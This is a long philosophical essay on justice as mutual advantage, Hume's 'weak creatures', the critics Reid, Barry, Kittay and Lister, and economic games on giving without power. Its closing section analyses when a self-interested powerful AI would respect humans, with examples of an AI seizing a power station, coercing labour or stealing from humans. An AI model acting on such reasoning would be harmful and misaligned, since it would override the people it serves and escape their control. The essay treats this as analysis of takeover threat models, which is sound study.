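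Suppose that, in the fund with two non-contributors, a ramp would allow one of them to contribute fully. If the fund now excludes her, the ramp would raise each contributor's net gain from 1.4 to 1.6, so the eight contributors would together pay up to 1.6 a period for it. If the fund already supports her, the ramp would raise each contributor's net gain from 1.2 to 1.5, so they would pay up to 2.4. Contributors therefore have more reason to help someone become productive if they are already obliged to support her. In both cases, they would refuse to pay for anyone whose needs cost more than this to meet, and they would gain nothing by buying equipment or training for someone it could not make productive.

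Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis (2005) propose that people with severe disabilities can contribute by trusting others, which raises the general level of trust in a society and so benefits everyone. Eriksson doubts that contributors would think the extra trust justifies supporting them, since people who need no support can be trusting too. The proposal also leaves out disabled people who are not especially trusting and those whose condition prevents them from trusting anyone.

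One could improve the argument by looking at how the fund treats vulnerable members rather than how they feel. Contributors who see the fund abandon somebody may worry that it will abandon them too, but they have little reason to if they know it excludes only people who have never been able to contribute.

The least demanding option is to count leaving others alone as a contribution. Andrea Sangiovanni (2007) argues that citizens have obligations of distributive justice to one another because they maintain the state together, partly by paying taxes and obeying the law. Someone who could do little else might still obey the law. Sisson and DeNicolo (2014) similarly count letting other people pursue their own gains in peace as a contribution.

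Eriksson objects that self-interested people would give others something in return for restraint only if they would lose more without that restraint. A person's share would then depend on how much trouble she could cause, and the disabilities that prevent people from working often prevent them from causing trouble too. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities could be violent, but they would be unlikely to hold back as part of a bargain, so others would gain nothing by offering them one.

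Contributors might instead agree to exchange like for like. People who produced goods would be entitled to goods, and people who only refrained from harming others would be entitled not to be harmed. Sisson and DeNicolo accept that the restraint they describe doesn't entitle anyone to a share of resources, although they offer other arguments for giving disabled people some. Someone who can't work needs food and care, which protection against robbery won't provide. Someone who can neither work nor harm anybody has no restraint to offer, so contributors would have no selfish reason to promise that person even protection from harm.

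## Why do critics hold that justice is owed without reciprocity?

Critics of justice as mutual advantage think people owe a promise of safety even to someone who can neither help nor harm them, and so has nothing to trade for it. Some argue from what it means to injure someone. Others argue from unequal bargaining power, or from the fact that everybody needs other people's care at some point in life.

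### Reid on injury

Reid, in *Morals*, the fifth of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), lists six ways of injuring someone: harming his person, family, liberty, reputation or property, or breaking an agreement with him. Hume's three rules of justice protect only property and agreements. Reid thinks people have a natural right to their safety, family, liberty and reputation that doesn't depend on any convention. If there were only two men on earth, one could still do the other an injustice by wounding him or locking him up.

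If this is right, Hume's thought experiments show less than he claims. In a world where food was as plentiful as air, people might have no use for property, but imprisoning an innocent man would still be unjust. Reid points out that a being who lived entirely alone could not practise justice, but it could not practise friendship or compassion either, and Hume does not call those artificial. Reid adds that even some property needs no convention. A right to life implies a right to the means of staying alive, so taking the food a man has gathered for today wrongs him in much the same way as attacking him.

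Reid hoped that Hume was thinking only of property and promises, and did not mean that killing an innocent man is wrong merely by convention. That reading is hard to defend, because Hume describes both war and the bodily punishment of criminals as suspensions of justice.

Reid's main argument starts from something Hume accepts, that gratitude and resentment are natural. To recognise a favour, a sensible adult must be able to tell what others owe her from what they don't. She doesn't regard it as a favour when a debtor repays her, however badly she needs the money. She resents a harm when she thinks it unjust, so she doesn't resent a falling stone, or a man who tramples her corn because he has no other way to save his life and who offers to pay for the damage. Anyone who feels gratitude and resentment in this way therefore has the idea of justice without any help from convention.

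Powell and Yaffe, in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice*, argue that Hume has to resist this argument at the start. On his own theory, if people naturally see some things as due to others, they will naturally approve of giving others what is due, and that approval is enough to make justice a natural virtue. But Reid also assumes that people can think of something as not due only if they can also think of it as due. Powell and Yaffe trace this assumption to Reid's theory of mind, which Hume rejects, and conclude that the two men's disagreement about justice is fundamentally about how the mind works.

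Someone who isn't committed to Hume's theory could instead object that people may naturally believe certain things are due to them and still be wrong, just as they naturally believed that the sun went round the earth. Reid answers that conscience perceives right and wrong as the eye perceives colour, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that conscience perceives anything.

Reid's argument makes Hume's treatment of the weak creatures harder to accept. Reid allows that infants and clever animals feel anger without any idea of justice. But Hume's creatures are rational, so on Reid's account they would also judge that humans had wronged them. Reid thinks Hume denies them rights only because they cannot defend themselves, which makes right depend on power, as in Hobbes.

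Reid also thinks that justice, as well as charity, requires people with stored wealth to provide for those who cannot provide for themselves. He says that sick children have a claim on their family's common stock, and that all mankind are children in God's family. A reader without Reid's religious beliefs needs another reason to accept that strangers have the same claims as relatives.

### Barry on bargaining power

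In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry contrasts two accounts of justice. On the first, justice arises because everyone gains from limits on the pursuit of self-interest. On the second, which Barry prefers, justice is tied to impartiality and consists of rules that people could accept as equals, whatever their bargaining power.

His book opens with a case from a lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, published in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighbouring rooms with thin walls, and both are free only at the same hour. Each would most like to play alone. If they cannot agree, both will play. Luke would prefer silence to that, but Matthew would prefer the noise. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's, because Matthew has less to fear from a failure to agree. Rawls complained that this divides the evenings according to threat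 advantage.

Barry argues that if justice consists of terms that leave everyone better off than no agreement, then what each party would have without one affects what counts as just. But what they would have often depends on strength, wealth or luck, none of which gives anyone a better moral claim. So a theory of mutual advantage can approve of terms that the weaker party accepts only because the alternative is worse. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, reports that Barry was most concerned with very unequal power, where the stronger party can dominate the weaker instead of cooperating, and the requirement of mutual benefit therefore allows deeply unjust rules.

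Gauthier's proviso answers only part of this objection, because it doesn't bind the stronger party where the imbalance of power is greatest.

Allan Gibbard replied that Barry had overlooked a view between self-interest and strict impartiality. On this view, people are committed on principle to treating others well if those others treat them well too. According to Lister, Barry answered that this amounts to returning like for like, so it still leaves out those who cannot provide benefits.

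### Do intuitions about justice have any authority?

Barry relies on the judgement that certain arrangements are unjust, and a contractarian can ask why anyone should trust it. Gauthier advised readers to trust theory instead. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer accepts even harsher results. According to Eggers, Stemmer thinks that the only interest everyone shares in small children is that the next generation should eventually take over from the present one. Stemmer thinks this interest supports some protection for children but not a general ban on hurting or killing them. Hobbes similarly wrote that a mother was by nature free to raise her newborn child or abandon it.

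Reid thought there could be no better evidence against a theory of morals than that it overturns the practical rules of morals. Contractarians can fairly reply that a strong feeling about what is just can be badly mistaken, since many European settlers apparently saw no injustice in how they treated Native Americans.

However, such examples don't support mutual advantage over its rivals. The settlers' feelings were wrong because they left out people who could not stop the settlers, and Stemmer's theory leaves out such people too. Contractarians also rely on an intuition when they claim that a person has reason to follow a rule only if it serves his interests. Most people are more certain that killing a child is wrong than that this claim is true. It would be arbitrary to distrust the belief about killing as a mere intuition while building a theory on the claim about interests.

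### Buchanan on who gets to contribute

In a 1990 article, Buchanan distinguishes two views about who has claims of justice. On the first, which he calls *justice as reciprocity*, only those who contribute to cooperation have such claims. On the second, which he calls *subject-centred justice*, a person's claims depend on facts about her, such as her needs or capacities, and not on what she can do for others.

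Buchanan also objects that people partly choose who can contribute. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes him as saying that a theory of reciprocity cannot assess a society's choice of framework "and hence the choice of criteria for membership in the class of contributors". One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. What someone can contribute depends on how others organise their work, as well as on her own abilities.
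2. People can organise their work in different ways.
3. So they partly choose who will be able to contribute.
4. This choice can do great harm to those it leaves out, so it can be unjust to them.
5. But if only contributors have claims of justice, those it leaves out have no claim against the choice.

Suppose ten villagers do all their business by word of mouth. They produce 100 and take 10 each. They then switch to written orders, which one of them cannot read. The other nine now produce 108 without her and take 12 each. They could still give her 10 and have almost 11 each, more than before the switch. But she no longer contributes to production, so if they care only about their own gains, they have no reason to give her anything.

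A contractarian could reply that she was a partner before the switch, and that a change which leaves her with nothing doesn't benefit everyone. But the theory measures gains against having no agreement at all, not against the old arrangement, and without an agreement the nine could have left her and started their own business. The others' need for her work protects her, and the switch removes that need.

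Buchanan's argument about frameworks supports only the claims of people who could contribute if others organised cooperation differently. Someone who could not contribute under any arrangement has a claim only on the subject-centred view. Defenders of that view have to explain which facts about a person give her a claim. Reid based natural rights on the nature of rational and moral agents, which would cover Hume's weak creatures but perhaps not a horse. If the capacity to suffer is enough, the horse has claims too.

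### Kittay on dependency

Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) starts from people who need care and the people who look after them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her objection as being that contract theories leave out dependants such as children and disabled people, and tend to underestimate the needs and interests of carers.

Carers lose out because caring leaves them with less to bargain with. Suppose each of two sisters could earn 30 alone, and they could earn 80 together. They split the surplus of 20 equally and get 40 each. Then one of them starts spending half her time looking after their father. She could now earn 15 alone, and together the sisters would earn 65. The surplus is still 20, so her sister still gets 40 while she gets 25 and bears the whole cost of their father's care.

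Gauthier's reply is that affections become a source of exploitation when they lead people to put up with practices that would otherwise be too burdensome, and he thought his theory helped to expose such exploitation. A contractarian can tell the carer that she is getting bad terms, but the way to improve them is to threaten to stop looking after her father, who will suffer if she carries out the threat. On a theory of mutual advantage, he would have no complaint of his own against either daughter unless they had promised to look after him in return for something he did earlier.

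### Nussbaum on disability, nationality and species

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that contract theories fail people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and nonhuman animals. She thinks these theories merge the question of who chooses the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. A person with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to help choose the principles, but they could still exist partly for her sake.

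This is a good objection to anyone who excludes her because she cannot sign a contract, but contractarians exclude her because the other parties would gain nothing by including her. Contractarians like Gauthier connect the two questions deliberately, because they think each party needs their own reason to accept the rules. Nussbaum therefore also needs to deny that a duty must benefit the person who has it.

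The same issue arises between countries. A poor country with little to trade and no means of causing trouble is like the villager who could not read. It may have been a valued supplier until its customers found a substitute. If justice rests on mutual advantage, its people then lose their claims on those customers, even though they may need help more than before.

### Rawls and the people he set aside

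Rawls rejects bargaining power as a basis for justice, but he first works out his theory for people who can all cooperate. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own talents or social position. Nobody can exploit a stronger bargaining position, because nobody knows whether she has one. Rawls thinks they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

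Rawls still speaks of mutual advantage, but he measures it differently. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him as denying that justice can rest on people's threat advantage or on their "de facto political power, or wealth, or native endowments". Otsuka takes an equal division as the benchmark from which everyone must gain.

In the earlier example, Gauthier's bargainers agreed on 100 for A and 40 for B. Suppose that taxes that equalized their incomes would discourage work and leave them with 50 each. Under lower taxes, A would work more, and they would end up with 75 for A and 60 for B, which is better for both than equal division. The agreement on 100 and 40 leaves B worse off than equal division would, so by this standard it is not to his advantage.

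Equal division protects B because Rawls would include him among the people who share the income, but Rawls may not include someone who produces nothing. Farrelly (2004), in *Contemporary Political Theory*, notes that Rawls develops his theory for the simpler case of "normal, fully cooperating members" of society. The least advantaged, whom the difference principle is meant to help, therefore do not include people with severe disabilities.

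This may be only a simplification, to be corrected later. Samuel Freeman defends Rawls by pointing out that Rawls thought people owed justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not that person could retaliate or produce anything. Rawls also said this capacity was sufficient for being owed justice but not necessary. But Lister observes that Rawls's reason for not requiring it was practical. Rawls thought withholding justice from those who lacked the capacity would put just institutions at too great a risk.

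Freeman suggests adding an insurance scheme for disability once a society has settled its basic principles. Jonathan Quong appeals instead to the natural duty to help people in distress, which a state may enforce when it takes many people to fulfil it. Lister thinks both proposals look ad hoc as long as the basic principles apply only to people who cooperate fully. He objects that on Quong's view, severely disabled people would have no right to any share without the duty of aid.

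On Cynthia Stark's reading of Rawls, everyone has claims of justice whether or not they can cooperate, and the demand for reciprocity applies only between people who are not dependent on others. She finds two themes in his work. One comes from Kant and holds that persons as such have claims of justice, and the other comes from Hume and connects justice with reciprocity. People can therefore lose part of their share for refusing to work, but not for being unable to. Her solution needs a way to tell who is dependent, and dependence is often a matter of degree.

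### Lister on being unable and being unwilling

Lister offers a reason for treating people who cannot contribute differently from people who won't. In his view, the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses fails to treat the others as equals, whereas someone too disabled to contribute shows them no disrespect and so keeps her full claim to a share.

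Only some duties depend on reciprocity. Lister thinks it is wrong to torture a captured torturer for some small benefit, even though he would have tortured his captors. He also thinks we must save a drowning man when this takes little sacrifice, even if he would not do the same for us. In these cases, a life or terrible suffering is at stake. An unequal division between two people who are both comfortable matters mainly for what it implies about how they regard each other, so Lister thinks neither has to share fairly with someone who would never do so in return.

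In the previous section's sickness fund example, the two original non-contributors lost their claim under mutual advantage when an accident disabled six of the eight contributors. On Lister's account they keep it, because they are still willing to do whatever they can. His account could also give a claim to Hume's creatures, who cannot resist humans but can reason. If they are capable of a sense of justice, they could recognise humans as equals and share with them. If they would, humans owe them a fair share despite their weakness.

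Lister applies the same test to poor countries. A rich country cannot refuse to share with them on the grounds that other rich countries don't share. It has to ask whether the poor countries would share fairly if they became the rich ones. He thinks that strong duties to share still require institutions that give each side reasonable assurance about the other, but that everyone has an unconditional duty to help create them. His later article, *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity*, presents this account as a way to reconcile reciprocity with a subject-centred ethic.

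The account still excludes some people. Lister accepts that nobody owes justice to beings who are wholly incapable of a sense of justice, except perhaps those who once had this capacity or will develop it, though he holds that causing such beings pointless suffering would violate a duty of humanity. Nussbaum argues against such views that people who cannot grasp abstract principles may still be capable of "complex forms of reciprocity", and Lister is willing to set a low threshold for having a sense of justice. But some people and most animals will fall below any threshold.

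Lister doesn't consider this a flaw. He worries that extending justice to more beings would weaken what it requires, and notes that Nussbaum, who includes people with severe mental disabilities, considers replacing the difference principle with an "ample social minimum". But one could extend some duties of justice without extending them all. Reid's list separates injuries to life and liberty from questions about sharing wealth. Lister already thinks the duties not to kill or torture are unconditional, so he could count them as duties of justice towards everyone they protect and keep the difference principle for people who can recognise one another as equals.

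### Mutual advantage as one layer of morality

Defenders of mutual advantage can also accept that it is only part of justice. Barry treats mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality as competing theories, but Wolff (1996) asks whether anyone should want just one of them to prevail. Schmidtz holds that any single principle is only one element of justice, although he places reciprocity at the core of a just society.

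Michael Moehler develops a theory with more than one level in *Minimal Morality* (2018). People who share moral ideals can live by them, but people in a diverse society also have to deal with others who don't share theirs. Moehler proposes rules for these dealings that each side can accept out of self-interest. Mutual advantage then serves as a minimal morality for people who would otherwise have no common rules.

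A disabled woman could have a claim under her neighbours' shared ideals even if they gained nothing from her. This is a good reply to critics who assume that anyone outside mutual advantage is outside morality altogether. But her protection would depend entirely on those ideals, so it would be weakest among people who didn't share them. If her neighbours stopped caring about her, mutual advantage would not protect her.

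A theory with several layers also needs a rule for which layer prevails when they conflict. Suppose the nine villagers would be better off giving nothing to the woman who cannot read, while their shared ideals require them to support her. If mutual advantage prevails, she loses her support whenever it leaves the others even slightly worse off. If their ideals prevail, the villagers owe her something that their own advantage doesn't explain, which is the critics' main point.

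### Can subject-centred justice explain why people should comply?

Under subject-centred justice, the reason a strong man must not rob his weak neighbour is what the robbery would do to the neighbour. If he asks why he should care, the answer doesn't include any benefit to him. Gauthier designed his theory to answer people like him, and contractarians often regard this as its great strength.

Hume considered a similar person, the "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever he can profit without doing much damage to society. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to convince the knave, and said that an honest man's heart rebels against such conduct. Reid replied with a dilemma. If the honest man's reaction includes a judgement that cheating is wrong in itself, then justice does not get all its merit from being useful. If his reaction is merely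 an uneasy feeling he has acquired, it gives the knave, who doesn't have the feeling, no reason to keep the rules, and even the honest man might wonder why he should let it cost him money.

Gauthier tried to answer the knave by arguing that people can often recognise cheats and refuse to deal with them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Hampton argued that people who valued one another only for the benefits of cooperation would probably fail to keep their agreements unless they also had some natural inclination to be moral. If she is right, a society based on mutual advantage also depends on people who care about acting rightly.

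Self-interest may also be the wrong kind of motive. Reid held that a man who pays a debt only to stay out of prison acts prudently rather than justly. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood similarly objects that if morality rests on self-interest, someone who wrongs another person has no reason to feel guilty. At most, he could be angry with himself for acting irrationally.

Subject-centred theories can appeal to motives that many people have. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that people want to live by standards they can justify to one another. Someone with this motive can see that his neighbour's weakness would not justify robbing him. Rawls thought that people also have a sense of justice, but that even under the best conditions they would not generally comply with just rules unless others did too. Subject-centred theorists have to account for this when they recommend institutions,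 because a fair law does little to protect people if hardly anyone obeys it.

Critics argue that a duty can exist even if some of the people who have it have no selfish reason to fulfil it. If duties required such a reason, nobody could owe anything to the powerless, since others by definition have nothing to gain or fear from them. Requiring one would therefore settle the dispute before anyone had considered the powerless person's claims.

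Mutual advantage doesn't supply the missing motive either. If A can profit by robbing B and has nothing to gain from B's cooperation, Gauthier's theory gives A no reason to hold back. A subject-centred theory may also fail to move A if he cares about nobody. But it implies that A wrongs B, so B has grounds for complaint and anyone strong enough to stop A has a reason to do so, even if B can never repay them.

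## How much protection does humanity give where justice is absent?

Hume thinks humans would owe the weak creatures no justice but would still be bound by "the laws of humanity" to treat them gently. Compassion and kindness would be the only check on what humans did to them. How well this would protect the creatures depends on what the laws of humanity require and on how people behave towards beings that cannot resist.

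### Why humanity binds without a convention

Humanity is one of Hume's natural virtues, so people have a motive to act on it apart from the sense of duty. In *Of Morals*, the third book of the *Treatise*, he contrasts it with keeping promises. Nobody would be inclined to keep a promise if they thought promises had no moral force, so this duty arises only once there is a convention. But people would help those in distress even if it were not a duty, because "our humanity wou'd lead us to it".

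A person who lacks humane feelings still has a duty to act humanely. Hume describes a man who feels no gratitude but does grateful things anyway, hoping to acquire the feeling or at least to hide from himself that he lacks it. A cold father has as much of a duty to feed his children as a loving one. But if no human being were inclined to care for children, Hume says, nobody would have a duty to do so. People therefore have duties of humanity because of what is normal for their species, which leaves it unclear what would oblige a rational being without such feelings, such as an AI, to act humanely.

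Sugden warns against reading the rich man's duty to help those in need as merely an imperfect duty, one that lets the giver choose whom to help and how much to give. The law in eighteenth-century Britain required every parish to use local property taxes to support its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children. Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen these practices as giving legal form to a natural duty.

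Sugden's view is convincing for parents. Nobody thinks a father may let his child starve as long as he pays his debts. It is less certain for the rich man, because Hume mentions that duty in a single sentence and doesn't say how much the man must give or who may demand it. In Scotland, where Hume lived, most parishes funded poor relief through church collections rather than a tax. Zagorac thinks that Hume recognises a few real duties of benevolence but treats other benevolent acts as admirable and optional. Hume praises the character of a man whose generosity reaches "even to the greatest strangers", but he doesn't say that everyone must do the same.

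The duties of humanity can be strict toward those close to us and optional toward strangers because they weaken with distance. Hume writes that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins, and his cousins more than strangers, and that people's sense of duty follows the usual course of their feelings. A father who neglects his child shows far less concern than is usual, but someone who ignores a stranger may show as much as most people would.

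This is a problem for the weak creatures, because how much people usually care about them sets the standard for how much anyone must care. Hume does say that people correct their feelings by a general standard when they judge one another. This correction helps them condemn cruelty, which most people dislike wherever they see it, but it helps less against neglect. If most masters let old or sick creatures die, a master who did so would be no worse than normal, and Hume would have difficulty explaining what was wrong with that master.

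### No property

Hume explains in the *Treatise* why kindness cannot protect what people own as property does. People think of a man's property as "fenc'd against every mortal, in every possible case", but kindness towards the owner is weaker in some people than in others, and Hume thinks this is as it should be.

Suppose one of the creatures has stored ten sacks of grain and can eat only four before the rest spoils. A human family nearby is hungry. If the grain were the creature's property, the family would have to ask for it or buy it. Humanity gives the family a reason not to let the creature go hungry, but little reason to leave it the other six sacks.

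Humanity gives possessions some protection. Hume says that it is crueller to take something from a man than not to give it to him, because people are more attached to what they have than to what they have never enjoyed. But he adds that they are attached to their possessions chiefly because they regard them as property that the law secures. Creatures without property, who held everything by human permission, would presumably be less attached to what they had. On this reasoning, taking it from them would be less cruel, so humanity would give them less protection.

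### No claim to press

Hume treats a failure in a duty of humanity as a fault in the person's character. A cruel master is a bad man, but it doesn't follow that his victims may demand better treatment from him.

In *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), the philosopher Joel Feinberg tries to explain what people lose when nobody can make such a demand. He imagines a place called Nowheresville, whose inhabitants can be very kind and can even have duties, but have no rights. If someone treats them badly, they suffer, but they don't think they had a claim to anything better. A creditor, by contrast, can insist on payment, complain if it doesn't come, or forgive the debt. Feinberg thinks people need to see themselves as able to make claims in order to respect themselves.

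Feinberg also considers a version of Nowheresville in which the inhabitants owe all their duties to a ruler. If one of them injures another, he wrongs the ruler but not the person he hurt. The weak creatures would be in a similar position if humans banned cruelty to them only because it upset other humans. Rosko would be too if Jane's duty not to hurt him were really a duty to Bob.

Making claims matters most to beings who can make them themselves, as Hume's creatures could if they had rights, because they can reason. A newborn cannot, and gains no self-respect from having a right, but she still benefits if somebody else may claim food and care on her behalf. Feinberg later argued that any being with interests, including many animals, can have rights that others claim for it.

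### No security against a change of heart

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old republican idea that a master's kindness is not enough to make someone free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is used kindly or never used. A slave with a gentle master may go for years without interference, but Pettit still considers him unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave has to watch his master's moods and be careful what he asks for, and he remains under the master's power even when he gets his way through charm or cunning.

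A master's kindness protects a slave less than a law would, partly because the kindness may end. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the master will die, sell the slave or tire of being kind. The chance that the kindness lasts twenty years is then only about 36 per cent. A law that protected the slave throughout would be worth a great deal to him, even if his present master never did anything it prohibited.

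Pettit goes further and claims that a slave is unfree even if his master is certain to stay kind. Such a slave is safe, but he can complain that he lives well only because somebody else allows it. This is a real complaint, but it may not be the most urgent one. A creature forced to choose between a reliably kind master and a law that guaranteed it very little might reasonably choose the master.

### Would a right protect them any better?

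A follower of Hume can reply that giving the creatures rights would change little. The creatures couldn't enforce these rights, so they would have to rely on humans to do it. Humans who had lost their compassion would ignore the rights as readily as they ignored the creatures' suffering.

Humans can make powerless creatures safer by enforcing rules against one another, even if the creatures gain no power themselves. Suppose nine humans keep one creature each, and each human independently has a one-in-five chance of turning cruel. If the creatures rely on kindness alone, each has a 20 per cent chance of having a cruel master. Suppose instead that the humans adopt a rule against hurting any creature, and that those who stay kind can enforce it as long as they are the majority. A creature then suffers only if its own master and at least four of the other eight humans turn cruel. The chance of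 this is about 1 per cent.

Under the rule, a creature no longer depends on the kindness of one particular person, but nobody becomes kinder. The benefit is much smaller if most people are likely to turn cruel. If each human had a 60 per cent chance of turning cruel, the rule would reduce a creature's risk only to about 50 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the humans turn cruel independently of one another. Gold on the creatures' land might tempt all nine at once, and then the rule would protect the creatures no better than kindness did. European settlers in America shared such a temptation, since many of them wanted the same land. The Humean reply is therefore right about a temptation that all the strong share, but mistaken about a master who is crueller than his neighbours.

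Under the English poor law of Hume's day, a pauper whom the parish officers had turned away could appeal to a magistrate, so he didn't have to rely on the officers' goodwill. But Parliament could change the law, and in 1834 it made relief much harsher for people who were able to work. Hardly any of the poor could vote at the time.

Pettit distinguishes domination by private persons from domination by the state, and he thinks people escape state domination only if they share control over their government. Rights could free the creatures from domination by their individual masters, but humans as a group would still dominate them as long as the creatures had no say in making or keeping the rules.

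### What people do when nobody can refuse

Hume says that compassion would be the only check on the strong, but he doesn't say how effective it would be. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar question with two games. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or refuse. If he refuses, neither gets anything. In the *dictator game*, the other player has to take whatever he is given, so a dictator who cared only about money would give nothing.

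Most dictators give something. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred published experiments, the economist Christoph Engel found that they gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. But more than a third gave nothing, and only about one in six gave exactly half.

Nelissen and colleagues (2009) report in *Take it or leave it* that proposers in ultimatum games usually offer close to half the sum, and that recipients often refuse offers below 30 per cent. They add that offers which look fair may come from a fear of refusal. Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse, so comparing the two games gives a rough idea of how generous people are without this fear. If the sum is 10 euros, a typical proposer offers nearly 5, and the average dictator gives 2.80. Dictators therefore give more than half as much as proposers on average, but the amounts vary widely and some dictators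 give nothing. This variation matters a great deal to a creature with only one master, because that master may be one who gives nothing.

Giving also depends on the circumstances. Reviewing earlier experiments, Vravosinos and Konstantinou report that dictators give less when they are more anonymous, and more when they know the recipient's family name. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators gave about 27 per cent under normal conditions, but about 37 per cent after doubling their money in a game of luck. Other experimenters have found that people give less when they feel more entitled to the money. Hume describes the power of humans over the creatures as "firmly established in nature", and masters who saw it that way would probably feel entitled to what that power brought them.

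### Little power can be worse than none

In the *delta game*, which Ramzi Suleiman introduced in 1996, a refusal multiplies both players' shares by delta, a number between 0 and 1. This is the ultimatum game when delta is 0 and works like the dictator game when delta is 1, because refusing then changes nothing. The table shows what happens if a proposer with 10 euros offers 2 and the recipient refuses.

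| Delta | Proposer gets | Recipient gets | Cost of the refusal to the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to vary how much power recipients had. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the proposer, but rose again when recipients had no power at all. If proposers had acted only from fear of refusal, their offers would have fallen steadily and been lowest when recipients were powerless.

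Handgraaf and colleagues attribute this rise to proposers feeling responsible for a recipient with no power, while they still saw one with a little power as an opponent to bargain with. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt, in which dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share the money fairly.

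Recipients did not foresee this. They expected to get more if they had more power, and they especially disliked having none. That preference may have been reasonable, because a higher average offer does not help a recipient whose dictator keeps everything. But being able to cost a proposer only 80 cents also gives a recipient little protection.

Hume writes as if humanity protected whoever is too weak for justice to protect. But if people outside the laboratory behave as these proposers did, some groups may get protection from neither justice nor humanity. They would be too weak to deter the strong but strong enough to seem like opponents, so they wouldn't arouse the concern people feel for the helpless. This could help explain why, as Hume put it, Europeans threw off the restraints "even of humanity" towards Native Americans, who fought back. This is only a conjecture, since racial contempt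 and the desire for land would explain a great deal without it.

### Trust and the power to refuse

People are more willing to trust a stranger if they can punish him afterwards. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016) gave 84 students at Leiden University a choice between dividing 20 chips themselves and letting a partner divide 60, with each chip worth 10 cents. Some could do nothing about the partner's division, some could cut both players' shares in half, and the rest could reduce both to nothing. Students were much more willing to trust the partner when they could refuse the division.

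In a second experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, the partners were mostly generous whether or not the other player could punish them. But they were returning a favour, since the other player had chosen to trust them with the money. Hume's creatures have no such choice, because humans can take what they want without being trusted.

Some people with power choose to give part of it up. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers decide whether the recipient could refuse their offer. A selfish proposer should deny the recipient this power, and so should a proposer who wants to be fair, since he can just give half. Yet a majority granted it. These proposers seem to have thought that a recipient should have a say in the division as well as a share. Humanity of this kind could lead the strong to give the weak rights as well as gentle treatment, but the weak would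 still be dominated if the strong could take those rights back at will.

### From the laboratory to Hume's masters

All these experiments involve small sums. The 60 chips in the Leiden experiment stood for 6 euros, and the researchers paid every student 3.50 euros at the end, so the students' choices seem not to have affected what they earned. Such experiments can show that many people give without fear of punishment, and how giving changes when the experimenter changes the recipient's power. They can't show how much people would give up if their farm or income were at stake, because a landowner would have to give up far more than a few euros to feel that he had acted decently.

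The dictator game also differs from Hume's case because the dictator starts with the money and decides whether to give some away, while Hume's humans covet things that the creatures already have. In a 2007 experiment, the economist John List let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave anything. Some of the giving in ordinary dictator games therefore seems to depend on giving nothing being the least generous option.

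Dictators in laboratory games are also usually chosen by chance and hold power for only a few minutes. People who are used to power may respond to suffering differently. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (Van Kleef et al., 2008), participants told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion as they listened. They were no worse at recognising what the other person felt, but they seemed less interested in forming a connection. A master who has commanded others all his life may likewise recognise their suffering without being much moved by it.

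## When would a powerful AI gain from keeping rules of justice with humans?

If humans are in the place of Hume's weak creatures, a powerful AI that considers only its own goals would gain from keeping rules of justice with them under any of three conditions: humans can set back its goals, humans supply something it wants and can withhold it, or other powerful agents will punish it for breaking those rules with humans.

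Suppose the AI gets its electricity from a power station that a town owns and runs. It can buy the electricity or seize the station. It has reason to buy if the townspeople could cut its cables in revenge, if only they can maintain the turbines and they would stop work after a seizure, or if a second, equally strong AI would attack anyone who robbed them.

Each reason can disappear while the others remain. The AI could guard the cables, build robots to maintain the turbines, or offer the second AI a share of the electricity. If it can force the townspeople to run the station, it can use their labor without keeping rules of justice with them, as the farmer does with his ox.

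The second AI needs its own reason to defend the town. If its reason is that it also buys the town's electricity, it will protect the town only while the town is useful to it. It might instead want every owner's property to be secure because it owns property itself, and that reason could remain after it no longer needs the electricity. But the two AIs could also agree to respect only each other's property, much as contributors to the sickness fund did better under a rule that covered only contributors.

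### How much would a superintelligence take?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economic work on when the strong have reason to spare the weak. Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with humans who can defend themselves and then weakens their position in stages.

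At first, a human government can punish the AI. The threat works only if punishing a theft costs humans less than putting up with it. If a theft costs them 10 and punishing it costs 6, they will punish, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it costs 15, they will let the theft go, and the AI, which can foresee this, steals. (The numbers here and below are illustrations, not Thompson's.)

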